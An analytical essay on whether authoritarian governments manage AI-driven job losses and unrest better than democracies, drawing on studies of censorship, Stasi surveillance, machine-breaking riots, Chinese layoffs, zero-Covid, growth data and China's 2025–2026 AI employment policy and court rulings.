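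A VPN that gives access to Instagram also gives access to other blocked sites. On the day China blocked Instagram, the number of new Twitter accounts on the mainland rose by more than 600 per cent, although Twitter had been blocked there since 2009. Twitter use did not jump in Hong Kong, where Instagram still worked, so the block is a likelier cause than interest in the protests. The new users mostly followed entertainers and athletes and at first wrote little about politics, but by their second day they mentioned Hong Kong's politics about as often as established users did. Blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages, including pages on the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, received about 160,000 extra views, though some of those readers may have been outside China.

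By a rough estimate, between 8 and 16 million people got round the firewall to stay on Instagram. That figure depends on guesses about how many users post each day and how many tag their location, so the true number could be quite different. It is much clearer that, by blocking the photo-sharing app, the government gave people who had shown no interest in politics a way to read about it.

Margaret Roberts, who studied the block with Will Hobbs, said in an interview on the website of Stanford CIS, an internet law research centre, that quiet censorship can work because most internet users are impatient. A government can change what they read by making some information slightly harder to reach and other information slightly easier. Obvious censorship shows people that the government has something to hide and gives them a reason to learn how to get round it. Chen and Yang saw this on a small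 scale in April 2016, when China blocked *The Economist* over its coverage of repression and the students who noticed spent more time reading it.

Obvious censorship can still succeed if a government backs it with enough force, as Iran's did in January 2026. Quiet censorship takes time to build, so governments tend to use the obvious kind in an emergency. If AI caused sudden mass layoffs, officials might have only days to respond to a new app that dismissed workers were using to organise. If millions of other people needed the same app for their work, blocking it would give them a stronger reason to install a VPN than the block on Instagram gave its users.

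### Censorship and persuasion by language models

Chatbots could make censorship harder to notice. Someone who opens a blocked website sees an error, and someone whose post disappears knows it is gone, but a chatbot's user sees a fluent answer and cannot tell what it leaves out.

Jennifer Pan, who worked with King on the 2013 experiment, and Xu Xu, who studied the Golden Shield, tested this in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked models from China and other countries 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer much more often. When they did answer, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

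A refusal is obvious censorship and may send a curious user to another model. A short, slightly wrong answer is harder to notice and probably works better. Governments can also influence a chatbot's answers without giving it a list of forbidden topics. Waight and colleagues made a small model more favourable to China's government just by training it on scripted news. Pan and Xu tested older models than the ones Chinese companies now offer, so the refusal rate may have changed.

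AI can also argue for a position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to each person, which many people fear most, had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive worked by putting more information in their replies, but they also made that information less accurate.

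As with German radio, the advantage goes to whoever controls the system, which could be an elected government or an opposition party. An autocracy can go further by making sure its citizens hear only one side. But the people in the British experiment had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, and most of Chen and Yang's students would not look at political news even when it was free. A chatbot can reach people who lack interest in politics, because they already use it for homework or recipes and may also ask it about a news story.

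### What the Stasi's informers cost

Few governments have relied on quiet control as heavily as East Germany. In the 1980s its secret police, the Stasi, had about 85,000 employees and 142,000 unofficial informers, who kept their normal jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured how having lived among informers affected people after East Germany ceased to exist.

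The government in East Berlin decided nearly all policy for the whole country, but it let the Stasi's district offices choose their own methods. Some recruited many more informers than others. In the county with the fewest, about one person in 830 was an active informer, and in the county with the most, about one in 97. Neighbouring counties on either side of a district border therefore had the same laws and economic plan but could have very different numbers of informers.

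Lichter and colleagues compared such neighbouring counties. A county might have had more informers because it had more dissidents, so they used only the part of the difference in informer numbers that reflected how heavily the Stasi recruited in the rest of each district. Their data came from a survey that had questioned East German households since 1990. They classified people by where they had lived just before the Berlin Wall fell, even if they had moved since.

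An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, which is more than a third of the average, had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers, 2003 and 2008 | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Income | €84 a month lower |
| Time spent unemployed, 1991 to 2010 | 1.4 percentage points higher |

People from these counties were also less likely to start their own businesses or take an interest in politics. The effects on any one person were fairly small, with the extra unemployment amounting to a little over three months in 20 years. But in a town with 50,000 such people, the lost income would come to about €50 million a year.

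Lichter and colleagues found that education explains much of the economic loss. They think people who trust others less also invest less in education. A simpler explanation for part of the loss is that the Stasi kept students it suspected out of university and blocked workers' promotions. In that case, some of the loss came from punishment rather than distrust, but it still resulted from state control.

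The main weakness is that neighbouring counties might have differed in other ways. The researchers controlled for local industries, the strength of the 1953 uprising against the regime, and voting and unemployment in 1933. Their estimates grew larger when they compared only counties that had belonged to the same province before the Nazis came to power, which makes older cultural differences an unlikely explanation. However, they measured the effects after reunification, so they can't say how much East Germany's economy lost while the Stasi was operating.

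This is the best evidence that surveillance has an economic cost beyond the wages of the people who carry it out. It is uncertain how much of that cost AI would remove. Replacing informers, who pose as friends, with cameras might spare people's trust in each other. Software that reads private messages could do more harm, because people would hesitate to confide in a friend if software on the friend's phone might report them. Much of the effect may depend on whether people notice the surveillance. Nearly 30 years after the Berlin Wall fell, people who had lived where informers were most common were still more likely to say that someone had denounced them to the Stasi.

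In Jackson's terms, the economic harm from Stasi surveillance is one of the costs that reduce a country's net benefit. But this harm appears late, and a ruler who wants to prevent unrest this year has little reason to worry about what people will earn in 20 years. The informers were still reporting when the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, but they did not save the regime.

### Whether a government can censor unemployment

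Chen and Yang's students had to read foreign news to learn about events they could not see for themselves, but a clerk who loses her job to an AI system knows about it firsthand. If state television tells her that displaced workers have all found better jobs, she will probably react like the Germans who already disagreed with what they heard on the radio. The comparison is limited because Adena and colleagues studied inherited attitudes rather than personal experience.

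But the government can hide from her how many other people have lost their jobs, whether AI or a weak economy is to blame, and whether anyone is protesting in the next city. Censorship affects what people believe even about the economy they live in. Chen and Yang's students became more pessimistic about China's growth and stock market only after they read uncensored news. The censors in King's experiment were best at removing the posts that would have told her about a protest.

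How well this works depends on how many people lose their jobs and how quickly. Suppose the clerk knows 50 working people well. If AI has displaced 2 per cent of workers, spread evenly across the country, she would expect to know one of them and might put it down to bad luck. At 20 per cent, she would expect to know ten. She would know even more if the layoffs were concentrated in her own trade, and those former colleagues would already be able to contact each other.

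Censorship is therefore least useful against sudden mass layoffs, which an authoritarian government is supposed to handle better, and most useful when job losses are slow and scattered and a country least needs special powers to cope with them. During mass layoffs, the government could still stop dismissed workers in one city from learning about those in another, which might keep many local protests from becoming a national one.

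Hiding unemployment also makes it harder for people to adapt. If the clerk doesn't know that AI is replacing bookkeepers all over the country, she may spend a year training to become one.

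## Earlier shocks: how autocracies and democracies bore the costs of rapid change

No country has yet had mass unemployment from AI, so the closest evidence comes from earlier upheavals. Machines replaced farm labourers, thousands of factories closed within a few years, and a new virus spread. Governments' records show how far they reduced the harm, how much they paid the people who suffered it, and how often they sent in soldiers or police instead.

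### Soldiers against machine-breakers

English workers twice rose up against labour-saving machines in the early nineteenth century. Britain was not yet a democracy, because only a small minority of men and no women could vote, but its parliament and courts could act independently of ministers.

The first rising, by the Luddites against textile machines, began in 1811. National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* reports that about 12,000 troops were sent against them, helped by thousands of informers. Some of the workers had also tried to negotiate with manufacturers. According to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, the authorities hanged 60 to 70 people. The movement collapsed, and textile machinery kept spreading.

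Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) gives this as one reason why Britain industrialised first. Earlier European rulers had often sided with the workers, because they feared riots more than they wanted cheaper cloth. In a well-known story, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because it would have made beggars of hand knitters. By 1812 Britain's ruling class expected to profit from machines and had an army to protect them. The Luddites' defeat therefore supports the claim that repression can overcome resistance to technology, but Elizabeth had more personal power than the ministers of 1812 and used it to keep a machine out.

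The second rising, the Swing riots of 1830 to 1832, was against threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. More than 3,000 riots broke out across 45 counties. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched old newspapers and farm surveys for mentions of the machines. In parishes where they found a mention, the chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent elsewhere.

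Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, when the machines were still spreading, soil type made no clear difference to unrest.

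The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. Courts commuted most of them, but 19 men were hanged and nearly 500 went to Australia as convicts. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong, probably because displaced labourers could find other work. That comparison is only suggestive, since the soil method did not work well on half the data. In an LSE blog post, Caprettini and Voth recommend welfare and alternative jobs instead of slowing the adoption of technology.

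Repression may also have failed to remove the barriers to new technology this time. A 2017 version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. This result deserves less weight because the published article leaves it out, but a farmer whose barn had burned down would plausibly hesitate to buy another machine.

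The riots also helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more men but not to the labourers. Two years later the reformed Parliament cut poor relief and pushed many of those who needed it into workhouses. Most workers waited a long time to share in the country's large gains from machinery. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent.

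### Twenty-eight million dismissed state workers

China's government carried out the closest modern equivalent to planned mass layoffs. State firms had promised workers a job for life, housing, health care and a pension, but by the mid-1990s many were losing money. In 1997 the Communist Party decided to keep the largest firms and sell, merge or close most of the rest. By the government's count, state firms laid off about 28 million people between 1998 and 2003, more than a tenth of all workers in Chinese cities.

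The government compensated laid-off workers in stages. For up to three years, a re-employment centre at the old firm paid each worker a small living allowance. Workers could then receive unemployment insurance for up to two years, and after that the poorest city households could receive a minimum income. The number of people receiving the minimum income rose from about 2.7 million in 1999 to more than 22 million in 2003. But many laid-off workers got little or nothing. The economists John Giles, Albert Park and Fang Cai surveyed five large cities at the end of 2001 and found that most people who had lost jobs depended mainly on their families.

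The Chinese government relied partly on suppression to contain unrest. In March 2002 tens of thousands of workers protested in the north-eastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang over severance pay, unpaid wages and corruption. Officials in Liaoyang paid some of the money they owed and arrested the organisers, two of whom went to prison for seven and four years. In *Against the Law* (2007), the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee describes how most protests of this kind stayed within a single factory, because each group of workers blamed its own managers or city. Many workers had also bought their flats cheaply from their employers, so they kept their homes when they lost their jobs.

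Laid-off workers found new jobs more slowly than official figures suggested, even as the economy grew. The government reported that about two-thirds of them had found new jobs by 2003, and its registered unemployment rate stayed close to 4 per cent. Shuaizhang Feng, Yingyao Hu and Robert Moffitt (2017) used household surveys and found that urban unemployment averaged 3.9 per cent from 1988 to 1995 and 10.9 per cent from 2002 to 2009, well after the main layoffs had ended. Other people, many of them women, had stopped looking for work.

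Even so, this is the best historical case for an authoritarian advantage. The Party dismissed tens of millions of people, stayed in power, and went on to govern one of the fastest-growing economies in history. An elected government would probably have moved more slowly. Poland was a new democracy when it began to close and sell its state industries after 1989. Unemployment passed 16 per cent, and in 1993 voters removed the politicians responsible and brought back the former communists, who kept most of the reforms and paid large numbers of older workers to retire early.

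### American factories and Chinese imports

The United States did worse with a much smaller shock. In *The China Syndrome*, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson (2013) compared local areas that made goods China had begun to export, such as furniture and toys, with areas that made other things. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. In later work with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, they put the total loss from 1999 to 2011 at 2 to 2.4 million jobs, less than 2 per cent of American employment.

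The US government did little to reduce the harm or compensate for it. Its programme for people who lost their jobs to imports paid out far less in the affected areas than disability benefits did, and public payments in total replaced only a small part of the lost income. Few workers moved away. Autor, Dorn and Hanson later found that the worst-hit places still had lower employment in 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports had levelled off.

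Many voters in these places turned against the existing parties' trade policies, though they did not riot. Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi estimated that if Chinese imports had grown half as much, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have voted for the Democratic candidate in 2016, enough to change the result. The new president then imposed tariffs. Elections gave the workers a way to complain, but their complaints took more than a decade to affect policy, and economists have found little sign that the tariffs brought the jobs back.

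The difference was not entirely due to the two political systems. China's layoffs came just before it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. Its economy then grew by about 10 per cent a year, partly by selling goods that American factories had stopped making. Older workers dismissed in the north-east seldom got jobs in the south's new export factories, which preferred young migrants. But growth created work in shops and construction and gave the government money for benefits.

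Most of these conditions no longer hold. China's official growth rate has roughly halved, its property market is in a long slump, and many countries already impose tariffs on its exports. A household with a mortgage is less able to live on a small allowance than one that bought its flat cheaply from a factory. China's shrinking working-age population does mean that fewer people need jobs. But the workers dismissed in 1998 were leaving inefficient firms for an economy that needed more labour. If AI caused new layoffs, it could also do much of the work at the firms that might otherwise have hired the dismissed workers.

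### Zero-Covid and its sudden end

The pandemic tested a different part of the argument, because the Chinese government set out to reduce the harm itself. Officials in Wuhan at first suppressed news of the virus, which let it spread. On 23 January 2020 the government closed off the city, and soon afterwards the rest of its province. It then kept the virus rare for almost three years with mass testing, contact tracing and local lockdowns, a policy known as zero-Covid. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang et al.) estimates that about 1.48 million fewer people died between January 2020 and November 2022 than would have in normal times.

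Officials enforced much of this policy through phones. Each person had a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could stop them from travelling or even leaving home. In 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings. When depositors set out to protest, officials turned their codes red, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts. Officials could use a system for reducing infections to suppress complaint without having to rebuild it. City investigators later found that 1,317 depositors had been given red codes this way, and punished five officials.

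Zero-Covid also became harder to sustain. The Omicron variant spread so easily that cities had to lock down repeatedly, and official growth in 2022 was 3 per cent against a target of about 5.5 per cent. In October a protester hung banners attacking Xi Jinping from a bridge in Beijing, and in November people demonstrated in many cities. The government had begun to reconsider the policy earlier that month, so it is unclear how much the protests hastened its end. On 7 December it lifted nearly all the restrictions at once. Police later detained some of the demonstrators.

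China was not ready to end its Zero COVID policy. Fung, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy*, note that a billion people had received Chinese vaccines by September 2021, but that these worked less well against Omicron. Beijing never approved the more effective foreign mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. The government had seven months to act on a published warning. In May 2022, researchers published a model that projected 1.55 million deaths if Omicron spread unchecked, and advised on how to reopen safely in stages.

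About nine in ten people caught the virus between mid-December and mid-January. China's disease control agency confirmed some 81,000 deaths, counting only those in hospital. The government did not publish full death records, so researchers had to work out the toll from other traces. Fung and colleagues found four national estimates:

| Evidence | People covered | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
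| Internet searches for mourning and funeral terms | Whole population | 0.71 million |
| Obituaries | City residents | 0.92 million |
| Survey asking about deaths in the family | Whole population | 1.35 million |
| Obituaries and internet searches | People aged 30 and over | 1.87 million |

These estimates are 9 to 23 times the official count. They differ partly because the researchers disagreed about how many people would have died anyway, and all four have a high risk of bias. The highest, from *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 million to 4.4 million. Two studies did have access to death records, but only for small areas. In one district of Shanghai, 20,990 people died in eleven weeks, compared with an expected 7,650 or so.

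Whether zero-Covid succeeded depends on the comparison. Huang and colleagues estimate that the policy saved 1.48 million lives before the exit, which then caused 713,000 deaths, for a net saving of about 767,000 lives. Using Xiao's higher estimate of exit deaths gives a net loss of about 390,000 lives. But both calculations compare China with a world that had no pandemic. If people in China had died of Covid-19 at the American rate, between 4 and 5 million would have died by the end of 2022. By that standard, the policy probably saved millions of lives, even after its chaotic end.

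New Zealand also kept the virus out at first, gave most adults an mRNA vaccine, and then reopened during 2022, with little or no excess mortality over the whole period. Being a small island country made this much easier, but its experience shows that an elected government could impose strict controls and, more importantly, prepare to lift them.

### Covid deaths in democracies and autocracies

China is one case, but several cross-country studies from early in the pandemic also seemed to show that autocracies did better, with more Covid deaths in democracies. Most of these studies relied on governments' own death counts.

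Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, compared those reports with excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. A health ministry can attribute a Covid-19 death to heart failure, but it is harder to hide the death itself. In 93 countries with reliable death records, governments that were more democratic reported more Covid deaths from March 2020 to December 2021. The relationship reversed for excess mortality, which was slightly lower in democracies, though this result was only just distinguishable from chance.

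The gap between the two measures was much clearer. After allowing for age, income, vaccination and the quality of administration, the most autocratic countries left out 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people each month than the most democratic. In a country of 50 million, that would be 6,350 more missing deaths a month. Belarus never reported more than 11 Covid deaths in a day before mid-August 2021. Neumayer and Plümper can't prove that any government other than Belarus's lied, since a narrow definition of a Covid death or a shortage of tests would also produce a gap.

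Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also found fewer excess deaths in more democratic countries. But only 10 of the 80 countries studied were authoritarian, and China was not typical of the rest. The democracy index they used also includes a score for how well a government functions, so the result may partly show that competent governments save lives.

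Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, tried to separate these two things in up to 175 countries. Capable states had fewer deaths. Democracy alone made no clear difference to actual deaths, but among capable states, democracies had fewer than autocracies. That last comparison matters most for AI, since any country able to deploy advanced AI quickly will have a capable state. But it relies on estimates for many poorer countries that do not publish full death records, and the estimate for any one country can be badly wrong.

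### Growth and the figures that measure it

The long-run record covers many kinds of change, not just the spread of one virus. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. They estimate that 25 years after a country becomes a democracy, its income per person is about 20 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

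The main difficulty is that dictatorships often fall during a recession, so the new democracy could get the credit for a recovery that would probably have happened anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compared countries whose incomes had followed similar paths beforehand. They also made use of democracy's tendency to spread through a region in waves, as it did in Latin America and eastern Europe, because a country's transition may then have more to do with its neighbours than with its own economy. The results were similar. Democracies seemed to invest more and spend more on schools and health, and they had less unrest.

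Other economists find a smaller effect or none. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness*, allowed the effect to differ between countries and found an average effect of 10 per cent. *Democracy Does Not Cause Growth*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, asked 165 experts why each country had become democratic. The benefit disappeared when the paper considered only transitions that had little to do with the economy.

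In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) separate full autocracies from hybrid regimes, which hold elections but tilt them or ignore their results. They find that hybrid regimes are about 20 per cent poorer than both democracies and full autocracies. Earlier studies that grouped all non-democracies together may therefore have attributed the hybrids' weaker economic performance to autocracy in general. On this evidence, a fully autocratic China would have no general economic disadvantage compared with democracies.

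All these studies use official income figures, which autocracies can falsify more freely than democracies can. Luis Martínez tested this in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) by comparing reported growth with night-time light recorded by satellites. Richer places use more light, and a statistics office can't alter a satellite image. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate growth by about 35 per cent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary gives the example of true growth of 2 per cent being reported as 2.7 per cent.

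With an exaggeration of that size, a country that grew by 2 per cent a year would report 2.7 per cent, and after 25 years its claimed income would be about 19 per cent too high. That is roughly as large as the benefit that Acemoglu and colleagues attribute to democracy. Martínez told VOA (2022) that in poor countries, the slower increase in night lights under autocracy appears only once they have become too rich to receive foreign aid. This suggests exaggeration rather than a difference in, for example, what autocracies' factories make, because a government has little reason to exaggerate its growth while aid depends on being poor.

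VOA reports that his model implies China's growth was overstated by about a third over two decades. An earlier Brookings study estimated that China's economy was about 12 per cent smaller than official figures showed. China denies manipulating its figures. Even after the larger correction, China would have grown faster than most democracies.

In *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run* (2015), Knutsen studies the part of growth that comes from better technology and finds faster technological progress in democracies. He argues that restrictions on speech and travel slow the spread of useful ideas and make it harder for firms to learn which ones work. This is evidence against the idea that autocracies are naturally better at putting technology to use. It is less persuasive for AI, because a Chinese firm can download a model instead of waiting for ideas to arrive through foreign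 books and visitors.

### Famine and the range of results

The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that no major famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that ignores the reports expects to lose the next election. Democratic India had food shortages after independence in 1947, but no famine on the scale of the 1943 Bengal famine, which killed two to three million people under British rule.

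In 1958 China's Communist Party launched the Great Leap Forward, which forced peasants into communes and set impossible targets for grain and steel. The famine that followed was the worst in history, killing perhaps 30 million people between 1959 and 1961. Local officials had reported enormous harvests, and Sen writes that the leadership believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than existed. But bad information was only part of the cause. The political scientist David Stasavage notes in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats* (2020) that senior officials argued fiercely about the signs of famine and still suppressed them.

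Central planning also raised the death toll in a way that honest reports might not have prevented. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared calculated that the 1959 harvest could have fed everyone. But the government set each area's grain quota in advance, based on earlier harvests, and adjusted it too slowly when crops failed. As a result, areas that produced more grain per person had higher death rates.

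Sen did not think this settled the matter in favour of democracy. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher death rate in ordinary years led to about 3.9 million more deaths annually than China's rate would have. Every eight years or so, these extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine. Indian newspapers and voters responded to sudden starvation but tolerated malnutrition and poor health care. Democracies could neglect AI's harms in the same way if those harms are gradual, as Barak suspects.

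Stasavage finds both kinds of autocratic response a thousand years earlier. During a drought in 1012, China's emperor sent 30,000 bushels of quick-ripening rice seed to the affected areas, with officials to teach farmers how to grow it. In 862, an earlier emperor had kept requisitioning food from two starving provinces to feed his armies. When famine struck England in 1315, Edward II could not hide it from his parliament, but he had too few officials to do much about it.

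Outcomes vary more under autocracy because so much depends on the ruler. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, which made the timing of the change more or less random. Economic growth often changed sharply, for better or worse, after an autocrat died, but it hardly changed after the death of a democratic leader, whose successor faced the same courts, parties and voters.

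People can easily draw the wrong lesson from a few autocracies' famous successes. Suppose that after a new technology arrives, five autocracies gain 15 points each, another five lose 5 each, and ten democracies gain 5 each. Both groups gain 5 points on average, but anyone who looked only at the best autocracies would think their system was three times as good. In 2020 many people compared China and Singapore with the United States. Few of them looked at Burundi, which expelled World Health Organization officials and whose outgoing president then died, reportedly of Covid-19.

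### A shock that is fast, long and aimed at skilled work

China's record suggests that an autocracy can handle the first few months of a crisis very well. In a lockdown, the same order works almost everywhere. Sudden unemployment is harder to manage because a government can't create 10 million suitable jobs by decree, though it could stop dismissals for a few months while it worked out what to do.

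Xi had tied zero-Covid to his own authority, so officials were still enforcing it in its third year, even though the virus had changed. AI may keep changing work for decades, and a policy for managing it would have to change far more often than zero-Covid did, since it might have to deal with translators' jobs one year and accountants' and programmers' jobs the next.

Skilled workers also have more income to lose than the people in these earlier cases. A flat allowance of 30 a month replaces 30% of the income of a factory worker who earned 100, but only 10% for a programmer who earned 300. Either the government pays much more per person, or the programmer's standard of living collapses. Some of England's threshers could move to a neighbouring factory town, but displaced office workers may have nowhere similar to go if AI is entering every office at the same time.

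Skilled workers are harder to ignore in an autocracy too. Threshing machines did not threaten the jobs of the soldiers and judges who put down the Swing riots. But more than half of the Chinese Communist Party's 100 million members have been to college, and many work in offices where AI could reduce staff. Dismissing them on a large scale would anger some of the people the party needs to run its censorship, courts and local government. The party would have good reason to protect them, even if that slowed the rollout of AI, and less reason to protect drivers or warehouse workers.

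American politicians could overlook unemployed furniture makers in North Carolina for a decade, but they would find it harder to overlook unemployed accountants and programmers in every large city. Those voters would probably get help sooner than the furniture makers did, but they might also demand that the government stop firms from using AI at all.

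## China's attempt to control the pace and the job losses, 2025 to 2026

Since August 2025, China's government has been pushing AI through the economy quickly while trying to contain the effects on jobs, which is almost exactly what the argument for an authoritarian advantage describes. The policy is a closer test of that argument than any earlier shock, though it has been running for little more than a year.

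The push began when China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set targets for the next ten years in AI Plus. By 2027 it wants AI deeply integrated into six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It also wants new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030.

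Analysts often describe the target as 70 per cent of key sectors adopting AI. The Chinese wording is vaguer, because it doesn't specify what the 70 per cent is a share of. A phone with a built-in assistant might count as much as a factory rebuilt around AI. Officials could therefore report success without much change in how people work.

AI Plus also included a short clause on jobs, which called for stronger assessments of AI's employment risks, for steering innovation towards uses that create jobs, and for reducing the impact on employment. The clause assigned nobody to make the assessments and set no consequence for a project that did badly in one. A few months later, a national standards group published guidance on how to assess generative AI's effect on jobs, but companies did not have to follow it.

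Voluntary guidance in China often becomes compulsory later. A rule requiring companies to label AI-generated content first appeared in a 2021 regulation that officials hardly enforced, and the detailed version was not complete until autumn 2025. If job assessments took as long, they would become binding around 2029, two years after the first AI Plus deadline.

### How officials came to worry

Chinese leaders had some reason to be relaxed about automation. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that income per person grew about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, amid almost constant upheaval. He thinks officials expected growth to take care of displaced workers again.

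The authorities' thinking began to change in 2024 in Wuhan, where Baidu, a technology company, was expanding its driverless taxi service. A local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. The letter spread online, and more people joined the argument two weeks later when one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the authorities then refused for several months to approve new vehicles for the service or let it expand to more cities. Two years later, the mass failure of driverless taxis in Wuhan led to a national suspension of licences.

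Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that the Wuhan episode made officials take job losses seriously. In one version he heard, taxi drivers had organised to hail the driverless cars and cancel at the last minute, which paralysed the service. Sheehan found no trace of this online. It may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed every mention, which would fit King and colleagues' finding that censorship concentrates on posts about collective action.

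In 2025 some of China's largest employers warned Vice Premier He Lifeng about what AI might do to their workforces, and he was "shaken", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Semafor. Sheehan heard that He Lifeng had commissioned a study of the problem, but treats this as a rumour. In September 2025 Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a government think tank, said publicly that widespread layoffs could cause social unrest, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025).

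Sheehan's small surveys suggest that Chinese experts quickly became more worried about AI's effect on jobs. Early in 2024 he asked about a dozen experts who advise on government and company policy to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. They ranked jobs sixth. When he repeated the survey early in 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other risks. He calls the surveys very unscientific, and a dozen selected people can't represent Chinese officials. But official language changed in the same direction. A 2024 government framework on AI safety described AI as "transforming traditional views on employment", and the 2025 version predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

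Bad news about jobs therefore reached China's leaders before any mass unemployment, which counts against the strongest form of the dictator's dilemma. But this news was fairly safe to deliver, because an employer who predicts that AI will replace clerks isn't accusing any official of failure. A mayor who reports in 2028 that the government's retraining scheme hasn't worked will be taking a greater risk.

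The government kept promoting rapid adoption of AI despite worries about jobs. In March 2026 it presented plans to parliament that relied on AI to create jobs and offset an ageing workforce. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, concluded in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that adoption was still a higher priority than preventing job losses. Three months later, the *Employment-First Strategy Plan for the 15th Five-Year Period* (2026) made avoiding large-scale unemployment a "bottom line".

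### What the courts decided

Arbitrators and judges acted before the ministries did. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract, with a month's notice or an extra month's pay, if a major change in "objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to carry out and the two sides can't agree on a new one. Several companies argued that AI was such a change. They lost in at least four published cases:

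| Published | City | Job that AI took over | What the employer had to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Beijing (arbitration) | Collecting map data | 791,815 yuan |
| April 2026 | Hangzhou | Checking the output of AI models | More than 260,000 yuan |
| June 2026 | Guangzhou | Graphic design | About 35,000 yuan, on top of 41,000 already paid |
| November 2026 | Yantai | Cashier in a finance department | 78,000 yuan, on top of severance already paid |

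The Beijing case set the pattern for later rulings. The employee had collected map data by hand from 2009 until the company automated the work in 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The arbitrator reasoned that a change in objective circumstances has to be unforeseeable and outside the employer's control, like a natural disaster or a new government policy. Adopting AI was the company's own decision, as Stephen G. explains in *China on AI Job Loss*.

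In Hangzhou, the company offered its 35-year-old supervisor another post at 15,000 yuan a month, down from 25,000, and dismissed him when he refused. The court found that the company was neither shrinking nor in difficulty, according to Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*. In Yantai, managers decided before opening negotiations that the cashier was unsuitable for any vacant job, and the company's own trade union objected to the dismissal in writing. Shuimu, a Yantai news site, reported the ruling in *Employee Dismissed on the Pretext of Replacement by an Intelligent System* (2026).

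These decisions are narrower than the ban on replacing workers with AI that headlines often described. Chen Shiyuan, the judge in the Guangzhou case, told Workers' Daily in *Is It Illegal for a Company to Lay Off Staff Because "AI Took the Job"?* (2026) that courts can't give one answer for every case. They have to ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. In her case, the company still needed designers and could not show that it had offered the man training or another post. The same test might allow a dismissal if AI permanently removed all the work a person could do for a company.

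The law has a separate route for collective redundancies after a "major technological innovation". In Zhou Qian's *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Your Job?* (2026), the law professor Shen Jianfeng argues that replacement by AI belongs under this route. A lawyer quoted in the same article says few companies have used it, because the criteria are unclear and the procedure is strict and expensive. A company that wants to replace 200 people may therefore have a better legal argument than one that replaces a single designer, but it has to involve the government first.

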